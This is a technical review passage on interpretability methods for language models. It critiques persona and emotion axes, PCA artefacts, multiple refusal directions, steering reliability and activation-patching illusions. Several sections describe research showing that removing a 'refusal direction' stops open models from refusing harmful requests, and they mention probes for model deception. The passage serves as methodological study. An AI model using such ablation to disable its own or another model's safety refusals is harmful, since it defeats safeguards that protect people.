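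Making two vectors per role could also have contributed. Since there were only 275 roles, at least 102 produced both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector in Llama, and at least 188 did in Qwen. The data therefore included many pairs that differed in whether the model still identified as an AI, which is close to what the first component supposedly measures. These pairs probably aren't the whole explanation, because the traits had none and still gave a similar leading component. Running PCA on the fully played roles alone would settle whether the pairs mattered.

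Lu and colleagues also suggest that the persona axes exist before a model learns to be an assistant. They ran responses written by the chat version of Gemma through the base version and recomputed the components. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to the originals. However, both versions processed the same text. The bard's answers were presumably poetic and the consultant's businesslike, so any model that represents style could produce similar components from this text. The check shows that the base model represents these differences, but not that it would organize its own characters along the same axes.

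A steering experiment is more informative because it used the base models' own output. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1, added it to the base versions, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, more often and religious purposes less often. The direction had a related effect before post-training, but the experiment did not test whether it was the base models' main axis of variation.

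### Emotion axes fixed by ratings

If knowing which responses came from the Assistant helps to choose an axis, ratings of many conditions should help more. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ratings to look for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), two dimensions psychologists often use to describe emotions.

For each of 27 emotions, the researchers subtracted a model's average activation on neutral texts from its average on texts expressing that emotion. They then centered the 27 differences and ran PCA. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal, so naming the components one at a time would have missed arousal. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from several components at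 once, which raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

Regression avoids rotation ambiguity because it gives the same answer for any choice of axes within the subspace. Let the columns of U be the component directions, Z the scores of the emotions on them, and β the regression weights. The fitted axis is w = Uβ. If we rotate the components by a matrix R, the directions become UR and the scores become ZR. The best weights become Rᵀβ, and the axis is

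(UR)(Rᵀβ) = Uβ = w

The result still holds for the ridge regression that Sun and colleagues used, because ridge regression penalizes the length of the weight vector β, which a rotation doesn't change. PCA determines only the subspace, and the ratings determine the direction within it.

The earlier example of harm and role-play, with directions 60 degrees apart, shows how this works. Each activation difference was (0.87(s + t), 0.5(s − t)), where s was the strength of harm and t the strength of role-play. If people rated each pair for harm, regression would give the weights (0.58, 1), because

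0.58 × 0.87(s + t) + 0.5(s − t) = s

Projecting a difference onto (0.58, 1) gives a reading for harm alone, because role-play cancels, which it doesn't for either principal component. Harm moves activations in a different direction, (0.87, 0.5), which is 30 degrees away. We can find this direction by multiplying each difference by its harm rating and averaging the results, since s and t are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding (0.58, 1) to an activation would raise the reading for harm by 1.33, but it would also lower the reading for role-play by 0.67.

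Sun and colleagues make the reading directions perpendicular before steering with them. Their method therefore imposes the right angle between the valence and arousal axes, just as principal component analysis imposes right angles between its components.

The axes also depend on who supplies the ratings. The researchers used each model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words, then replaced them with human ratings. Human ratings raised the correlation for arousal in all three models, from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama. The valence axes from the two sets of ratings had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. For the arousal axes, the similarity was only above 0.65, so they could be as much as 49 degrees apart.

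A regression on 27 emotions can also fit noise. With ten components and random ratings, ordinary regression would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6. A more demanding test used human ratings of 44,728 words that were not used in the original fit. Projections of the model's activations on these words correlated at 0.71 with valence, but only 0.23 with arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that isolated words lack the context that arousal depends on, though overfitting could also explain part of the drop.

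When the researchers projected the emotions onto the two axes, they saw a circle similar to one in psychology, and they note that Anthropic researchers independently found such an arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured circularity by dividing the mean distance from the center by the standard deviation of the distances, which gave 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disk would give about 2.8, so only the Llama result looks much like a ring. The researchers chose the axes to match the ratings, so a circle is unsurprising if the ratings themselves form one.

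The steering results support a valence dimension more strongly than they support separate dimensions for valence and arousal. Steering along the valence axis raised the valence of Llama's text by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 or lowered it by 0.16, with little effect on valence. But steering toward positive valence also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering toward higher arousal did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to language, because people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

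Steering Llama toward higher arousal also made it refuse less and agree with the user more often (sycophancy), while steering it toward lower arousal made it refuse more. The proposed explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", have output vectors with lower valence and arousal than words typical of compliance. If so, steering changes refusal partly by changing the probability of particular words, and "arousal" only partly describes what the direction does.

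Unlike the persona study, this one tested nine random directions, and none clearly affected refusal. This is puzzling for the three that supposedly lay in the valence–arousal plane, where every direction is a mixture of the two axes. Both axes affected refusal, so most mixtures should have affected it too, unless the two effects cancelled.

### Waves and arches from smooth data

Components can also look meaningful just because the data vary gradually. Suppose a researcher writes four versions of a persona prompt, each of which adds something new to the last. The activations are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Centered PCA gives these scores:

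| Version | First component (68% of variance) | Second component (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The data consist of three equal steps in perpendicular directions, each leading from one version to the next. The first component follows the order of the versions. The second is the third step minus the first, and it separates the two ends from the middle, so plotting the two components against each other gives an arch. This pattern is not evidence of a separate "extreme versus moderate" feature, because the steps alone produce it.

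With more steps, the scores become waves, and each successive component has a higher frequency. In a long random walk through many dimensions, the first two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance, so a few components can explain most of the variance even when every step is random.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss this problem in neuroscience, where Shinn had shown that smooth or slightly shifted signals produce "phantom oscillations" in PCA. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but each has a small time shift τ. The response of a neuron is then approximately

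z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. Because τ differs between neurons, PCA finds an extra component shaped like the slope, which is positive before the peak and negative after it. There is only one signal, and the second component comes from the timing.

The same thing can happen when researchers apply PCA to the turns of a conversation, the layers of a model or the stages of training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in PCA plots aren't necessarily meaningful. The researchers trust the turning point in their own plot only because it matches a change in the model's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

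In language models, a curve can also be a real property of the representations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives wave-shaped components from regularities in how often words occur together, and finds the predicted curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. A linear probe can still recover a quantity such as the year from these components. The model may therefore represent time along a curve without using any one component as a separate feature.

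Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, suggest two checks. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for the numbers of protons and neutrons formed a helix in the leading components. First, they kept only the leading components, and the networks retained most of their accuracy. This is evidence that the subspace matters, but not that its individual axes do, because rotating the retained components would leave the result unchanged. Second, they looked for structure that smoothness wouldn't produce and found that the vectors for even and odd numbers of protons separated.

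By this standard, the persona results don't look like an arch. In the example above, the versions at the ends of the first component are also at an extreme of the second. The default Assistant is at one end of the first persona component but well inside the range of the next nine. The persona drift measurements also avoid the problem, because Lu and colleagues projected conversations onto an axis they had already computed from separate data.

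Another check is to shorten the range of conditions. If we drop version 4 from the example and repeat the PCA, version 3 becomes an end point and moves to the same side of the second component as version 1. Version 3 itself has not changed, so it would not have moved if the component measured one of its real properties.

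## What happens when the dataset changes

If a direction is a unit of the model's behavior, a new set of prompts that elicits the same behavior should yield roughly the same direction. In practice the direction often changes, but sampling noise, the choice of comparison prompts or the wording of a benchmark can cause some of that change. A low cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model has two mechanisms.

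### Eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that the model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a human. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

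Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should decline and 32 it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions range from −0.06 (incomplete requests and XSTest) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime), and are typically 0.4–0.6. The average similarity is 0.71 among the seven safety-related directions, which include XSTest, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct directions.

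### How much sampling noise to expect

A direction estimated from 32 prompts in each group can be far from the true one. Let δ be the length of the true difference between the two groups' averages, and suppose activations vary around their group's average with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The average of n prompts has an error variance of σ²/n per dimension, and subtracting two such averages doubles this to 2σ²/n. Across all d dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 2dσ²/n.

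Now take a second estimate from new prompts. The two errors are independent, so they contribute nothing to the expected dot product of the two estimates, which is δ². But each error does add to the squared length of its own estimate, which becomes δ² + 2dσ²/n. The cosine similarity is therefore about

δ² / (δ² + 2dσ²/n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 32, the error term is 256σ². If δ = 16σ, the cosine is 256/512 = 0.5. Two researchers using different samples of the same category would get directions 60 degrees apart, even though a classifier using the true direction would almost never make a mistake. A cosine of 0.5 between two categories therefore means little until we know r, the cosine between two samples of one category. If the true directions of two categories have a cosine of c, we should expect to measure about c√(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the values of r for each category.

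Joad and colleagues measured r by redrawing the 32 prompts on each side from the same category, and the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96–0.99. These figures are somewhat inflated because some categories had few prompts. The hate speech pool contained 47, so two samples of 32 share about 22 prompts on average. In the example above, this much overlap alone would raise the cosine from 0.5 to 0.67.

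An appendix has a better test, using a pool of 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones. Directions from small, non-overlapping samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool, and split halves had a cosine of 0.92 with each other. These numbers fit the formula, which predicts that a sample's cosine with the true direction is √r, since √0.92 ≈ 0.96.

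With r = 0.92, noise would lower a true cosine of 0.60 only to 0.55, so it can't explain most of the differences among the 11 directions. But this r is for the mixed pool, and a single category could be noisier.

Real noise also isn't equal in every dimension. The formula still works if the total variance replaces dσ², but individual cosines vary more. With equal noise, cosines in the example would typically stay within about 0.01 of 0.5. If the same total variance were confined to ten dimensions, they would scatter by nearly 0.2, and one pair of samples would be weak evidence.

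### The comparison prompts matter too

Ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same benchmark, WildGuardMix, which raises the cosines between them. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, humanizing requests and harmless requests form an equilateral triangle. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives directions 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, because both include the same movement away from the harmless prompts. That movement might reflect refusal or, just as easily, something odd about WildGuardMix's harmless prompts. Moderate cosines are therefore weak evidence for either a common refusal component or separate ones.

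Only XSTest uses its own harmless prompts. Its direction has an average similarity of 0.55 with the other six safety directions, which average 0.77 with each other.

Changing the benchmark changes the directions even when the type of contrast stays the same. Directions for refused harmful prompts against answered harmless ones had an average cosine of 0.70 between XSTest and the large mixed pool, compared with 0.92 within the pool. So 0.70 is a better baseline than 0.92 for comparing categories from different benchmarks. The safety directions from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, another benchmark, have a cosine of 0.66, which could be just a benchmark effect. The average cosine of 0.42 between safety and non-safety refusals is harder to explain this way.

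Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions simply reflect the prompts' topics. Every category covered many topics, and no topic accounted for more than 12% of prompts. They then had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but invite another type of refusal, and steered with the resulting directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced only 4–7 more refusals of the intended type, which could be chance, and two had no measurable effect. The claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing therefore depends heavily on one rewrite.

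A more revealing comparison is in the same appendix as the split halves. The usual refusal direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so harm and refusal change together. The researchers also computed contrasts in which only refusal changes:

| Contrast | Cosine between split halves | Cosine with the usual refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refused, minus harmless and answered | 0.92 | – |
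| Harmful and refused, minus harmful and answered | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Harmless and refused, minus harmless and answered | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Noise can't explain a cosine as low as 0.10, because with split-half cosines of 0.92 and 0.77, it would lower the true value by only about 16%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests and isn't a generic refusal axis. This is a serious problem for the name "refusal direction", although harmless requests that a model refuses are unusual prompts and introduce their own confounds.

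### Different directions, similar trade-offs

Steering with each of the 11 directions increased refusal. At the highest strength, Gemma refused roughly 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts with every direction. This similarity isn't very informative, because the directions' effects on refusal can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything.

Moderate strengths are a better test. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. But much of this variation disappears after adjusting the strength. With the humanizing direction at a strength of 60, Gemma refused 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the hate speech direction at 30, it refused 98% and 65%. The directions therefore seem to have a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal but need different strengths to reach the same point on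 it.

The refusal rates without steering are less certain. The researchers chose test prompts so that the unsteered model should refuse half of each group, but Llama 3 8B refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Gemma's unsteered over-refusal rate was probably also below 50%, since weak steering toward refusal gave rates of only 20–29%.

The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. Under the humanizing direction, all 25 of Gemma's refusals in one test cited its limits as an AI. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the humanizing direction most often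 led to safety-style refusals.

Removing a direction gave more mixed results. After the researchers removed a single safety direction from Gemma, it still refused 0–15% of the safety prompts it had originally refused, compared with 34–45% in the four non-safety categories. The loss of more than half of the non-safety refusals suggests that the two kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism.

Joad and colleagues also removed each of the 11 directions separately and found that most removals had little effect on a common set of prompts. They interpret this as poor transfer between categories. But in Gemma, removing the humanizing direction eliminated under 2% of refusals even in the group of categories that includes humanizing requests. If removing a direction has little effect even on its own category, a small effect on other categories doesn't show that different categories use different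 directions.

By contrast, a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reportedly eliminated 70–87% of refusals across the three models. These figures don't match the appendix, where such mixtures averaged 35–46% and the higher figures come from directions built in other ways. The effect also varied with the prompts drawn. In Qwen 7B, directions built from five draws of the same mixture eliminated between 17% and 64% of refusals.

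### Shared latents and changing labels

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. They ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten latents also increased both refusal and over-refusal, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects. A reconstruction from top-ranked latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85–0.97 with the original direction, depending on the category.

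The researchers describe a core of latents shared by all categories, plus a tail of more specific ones, such as those for harassment or requests involving audio. The idea is plausible, but their estimate of the core's size can't be right. They report that 878–893 latents, depending on the layer, appear in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Yet some pairs of categories share only 731–787, and any latent shared by all 11 categories must also be shared by every pair.

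Ties might also inflate the pairwise overlaps. Two random lists of 1,000 out of 16,384 latents would share only about 61. But a sparse autoencoder activates few latents at a time, so on a small set of prompts, fewer than 1,000 latents may be more active on the refused ones. If latents tied at zero filled the remaining places in numerical order, every list would end with many of the same latents.

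The latents' labels changed with the dataset. Latent 7137 was labeled "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. Joad and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the latents are sensitive to context. However, the language model that wrote the labels saw only the 20 prompts in each dataset that activated the latent most, so it would have been very unlikely to mention missing files if the dataset contained only requests about crime.

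### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with a date and described an event, and in a collection of novels, on sentences about people taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

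The researchers examined neurons across four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear but misleading meaning for a neuron.

To test whether neurons were special, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or had the highest scores along some direction.

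| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest scores for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The test covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, so it can't rule out a modest difference, but it shows that a recognizable theme is poor evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit. One explanation is that sentences with similar content cluster in activation space. The highest-scoring sentences along almost any direction then tend to come from a few clusters, and a different dataset has different clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues also suspect that annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

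Different standards may explain why this result seems to conflict with the rotation test on AlexNet, where the original units did much better than rotated ones. The AlexNet test used concepts labeled in advance, whereas the BERT annotators could name any pattern they noticed, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Some directions did keep a stable meaning across datasets. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron for about a quarter of word-neuron combinations, but only 1.9% of combinations showed this pattern in all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one dataset but almost none in all four, so many of the patterns found in all four are probably real, and this small set is worth investigating.

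### Prompt formats and reliable steering

Directions also depend on how researchers phrase the prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt styles on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions. They varied whether the prompt included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five examples.

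Vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. This wasn't sampling noise, since each vector used 250 training samples, and vectors made from 200–500 samples in one format have cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. One likely cause is that the researchers recorded activations at the answer token when the prompt included an answer, and at the token before the answer would appear when it didn't, and the model computes different things at these two positions.

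The formats worked about equally well on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

In the later thesis, Braun compared the formats question by question. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were mostly easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. The formats were much less consistent in which individual questions responded, and some pairs had negative correlations. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore work on different inputs, which makes it harder to treat them as two estimates of one unit.

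Two properties of the training data predicted reliable steering across the 36 datasets. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the overall mean difference. The other was separability, the gap between the average positive and negative activations along the steering vector, divided by the spread within each group. Both make sense because adding one fixed vector works best when every example needs roughly the same change.

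Estimating a direction also takes more data when the individual differences agree less in direction. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the squared length of the noise in a single pair is about 3 times that of the mean in the first case and at least 15 times in the second. By the earlier formula, the mean differences from two independent samples of 32 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.91 for the most steerable behaviors but at most 0.68 for the least steerable. A sample size that works for refusal may therefore be far too small for another behavior.

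A more stable direction doesn't necessarily steer better, though. With formats that included an instruction but no answer, 10 pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the full-data vector, but these vectors didn't steer better than those from other formats. The instruction may explain both results, because repeating similar wording in every pair adds nearly the same vector to every difference, even if that vector has little to do with the behavior.

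### Checks for a proposed direction

The first check is split-half stability. Researchers should divide the prompts for each category into two halves, compute a direction from each half, and repeat this with many different splits. If the two directions from the same category have a cosine of 0.6, then a cosine of 0.5 between categories is no evidence that the categories differ. When the prompts come from a few templates, a random split will put the same templates in both halves, so researchers should assign each template entirely to one half.

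The next check is to test the direction on new prompts. If the groups in the earlier noise example had no true difference, the estimated difference would still have a length of 16σ, and the 64 prompts used to compute it would appear to form two groups 16 standard deviations apart. On new prompts, the expected gap would be zero. Classifiers have the same problem. Braun found directions that completely separated the positive and negative activations even in a dataset that was hard to steer, but with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

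New prompts should also come from other benchmarks and settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a lie detector can be nearly perfect on data like its training set and worse than chance elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends applying one fixed direction to every condition and reporting its results alongside those of directions refitted for each condition. If only the fixed direction fails, the model may still represent the property along a different direction.

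Matched controls help show what else a direction measures. For refusal, this means including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, as in the three contrasts above. For comparisons between models, it means using the same chat template. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar case in work on truthfulness. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with grammatical polarity, and adding negated statements separated the two.

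A control can also show that two directions are more alike than they seem. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared a model's direction for instructed deception with its direction for unprompted deception. Their cosine similarity rose after the researchers removed the direction that distinguished the two settings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that eight existing probes for truth and deception differed most in the composition of their training data.

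Combining datasets is a partial remedy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truthfulness together and found five perpendicular directions that were accurate on all of them, along with others that worked in only one domain. Probes trained on single datasets didn't naturally find this structure. As with the components of safety training, however, these five directions needn't be five features. Pooling also doesn't always improve prediction. *The Geometry of Lies* cites an earlier result in which a pooled probe did no better than the best probe from a single setting.

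Finally, researchers should put random directions through every step they apply to the proposed direction, including blind labeling. For interventions, a completely random vector is a weak control. A stricter control is to shuffle the prompts' labels and recompute the difference of means. This direction has the same kind of sampling noise as the original but no systematic connection to the behavior. If it steers the model nearly as well when rescaled to the original's length, the original result probably had little to do with the contrast in the prompts.

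## What steering and ablation experiments show

Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a model uses a direction, since finding the same direction in several datasets doesn't establish this. A direction is sufficient for a behavior, at least in the setting tested, if adding it produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it stops the behavior. But many directions can pass both tests, including some that the model never normally uses.

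### Several directions can pass both tests

In the earlier toy model, the tendency to refuse equals the sum of the activation's first and third entries. The harmful request had the activation (4, 1, 5), which gives a tendency of 9, and the harmless one had (3, 1, 3), which gives 6. Suppose the model refuses when the tendency exceeds 6.5.

To remove the direction (1, 0, 2) from the harmful activation, we divide their dot product, 14, by the direction's squared length, 5, which gives 2.8. We then subtract 2.8 × (1, 0, 2) from the activation. This leaves (1.2, 1, −0.6), which has a tendency of 0.6. The table lists the results for this and four other directions.

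| Direction | Tendency after adding it to the harmless activation | Tendency after removing it from the harmful activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 9 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0, 1) | 10 | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 7 | 4 |

Adding any of the five directions makes the model refuse the harmless request, and removing any of them makes it answer the harmful one. But the model uses only the sum of the first and third entries, which corresponds to the direction (1, 0, 1).

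Removing a direction can also fail to reveal that the model uses it. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first or the third entry exceeds 3.5. Removing (1, 0, 0) from the harmful activation doesn't stop the refusal, because the third entry is still 5. A researcher might conclude that the first entry is irrelevant, although adding 1 to it makes the model refuse the harmless request.

Even so, interventions can show things that a decomposition can't. For example, Llama's components ranked differently by causal importance than by singular value.

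### From one refusal direction to cones

The best-known intervention result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the paper identified a direction that controlled refusal by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper therefore called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

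This is strong causal evidence, and it holds across many models. But Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions at many places in each model and chose one by its effects, so their search can't determine how many other directions would also work. The word "single" in the paper's title is justified in the sense that one direction was enough.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions with the desired effects on refusal. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination

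λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which b₁ to bₙ are its basis vectors and none of the weights λ is negative. The search tried to make every direction in the cone control refusal. It succeeded for cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

The basis vectors are at right angles because the algorithm applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization after each update, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with the ones before it. The researchers did this to keep the search from returning nearly the same vector several times. The right angles, like those between principal components, are therefore not a finding about the model.

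A cone doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms, either. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the edges of a two-dimensional cone. Adding any direction of length 1 in that cone raises the tendency by at least 1, and removing any such direction from the harmful activation lowers the tendency to 5 or less. So every direction in the cone passes both tests, even though the model computes only one sum.

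The same construction works in five dimensions if the model adds up five entries and removing any one of them brings the total below the threshold. Each entry then contributes only about a fifth of the total, so directions at the edges of the cone have a smaller effect than in two dimensions. Similarly, when Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, the least effective ones became less effective as the number of dimensions increased. The decline was slower in larger models, possibly because their wider residual streams leave more room for perpendicular directions that work.

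The researchers also have evidence that the directions do different things. When they sampled a few directions from a cone in Gemma 2 2B and picked the best one for each prompt, they did better than by sampling the same number of varied responses with one direction. The advantage disappeared with more samples. The same result could occur if the model's behavior depended only on the sum of the activation's entries. For example, (7, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 5) both sum to 10, but removing the first entry would affect a harmful prompt with the first activation more than one with the second.

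### Testing whether directions are independent

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and removing either direction changed the other's cosine similarity with the activations in later layers. Within a single layer, removing one of two perpendicular vectors doesn't change the component along the other. But later layers compute new activations from what remains, and those computations can make the component along one direction depend on the component along the other.

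The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They repeated the search with a penalty for violating this condition in the first 90% of layers, and still found several directions that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, and removing at least four had a larger effect than removing the difference of means.

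This is better evidence for separate influences on refusal than the cones are. It is still compatible with one final decision, because two independent influences can feed into the same sum. In the toy model, removing the first entry leaves the third unchanged, and removing both has a larger effect than removing either alone. Each additional direction found by the search was also less effective than the one before, as we would expect if the search were running out of either mechanisms or room.

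The search optimized every new direction to reproduce the same target responses, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the original difference of means. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited the search's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

The optimized directions had fewer side effects. Removing the difference of means from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the optimized direction. The difference of means therefore seems to include something besides refusal that the model uses to answer these questions.

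Refusal directions probably capture harmfulness in part. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Joad and colleagues also found that directions from different refusal categories can have similar steering effects, so neither a shared effect nor a difference in angle is enough to determine how many mechanisms there are.

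### An intervention that opens a dormant path

In the examples so far, every successful direction overlaps with something the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can succeed without this overlap. The paper studied activation patching, which replaces part of an activation on one input with the corresponding part from another.

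A small example is a network that copies a number. For an input x, its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is the third value plus twice the second, which equals x. The third neuron passes x to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing only the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. If we instead patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons, the two activations differ by 2.83 along this direction because the first neuron differs. Adding 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

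This patch succeeds without changing the third neuron. The first neuron, which has no effect on the output, supplies the information about the new input. The second, which is normally inactive, carries that information to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

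How many directions work? Write w₁ = (1, 0, 1) for the weights into the neurons and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) for the weights out of them. Patching from x′ into x along a vector v of length 1 gives the output

x + (x′ − x)(v·w₁)(v·w₂)

The patch fully succeeds whenever the two dot products multiply to 1, and infinitely many directions meet this condition. Only one of them, (0.71, 0, 0.71), always produces an activation the network could have produced by itself. For example, it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5). Even patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs naturally, but this is harmless because the output ignores the first neuron.

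The difference of means between large and small inputs would also point along (0.71, 0, 0.71). Averaging can't produce the illusory direction here because the second neuron never varies. The risk of finding an illusory direction comes from searching for directions by their effect on the output. However, adding a difference of means at high strength can also push activations outside their natural range.

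### Evidence from GPT-2, and a reply

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence that introduces two people and then has one of them, named again, give something to the other. The correct completion is the recipient's name, which has appeared only once. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching, to look for information about the order of the names. They searched both a layer's neurons, which earlier work had found contribute little to this task, and the residual stream.

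The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the goal of the patch.

| What the researchers patched | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

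Most of the effect in the neurons depended on a disconnected part of the direction, meaning a part that does not affect the layer's output. No part of the residual stream was disconnected from everything later, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected there if it did not affect three attention heads important for this task. The effect of the residual-stream direction hardly depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation worked nearly as well. The researchers also replaced the weights around the neurons with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. An effective direction can therefore exist in a layer that has no trained mechanism.

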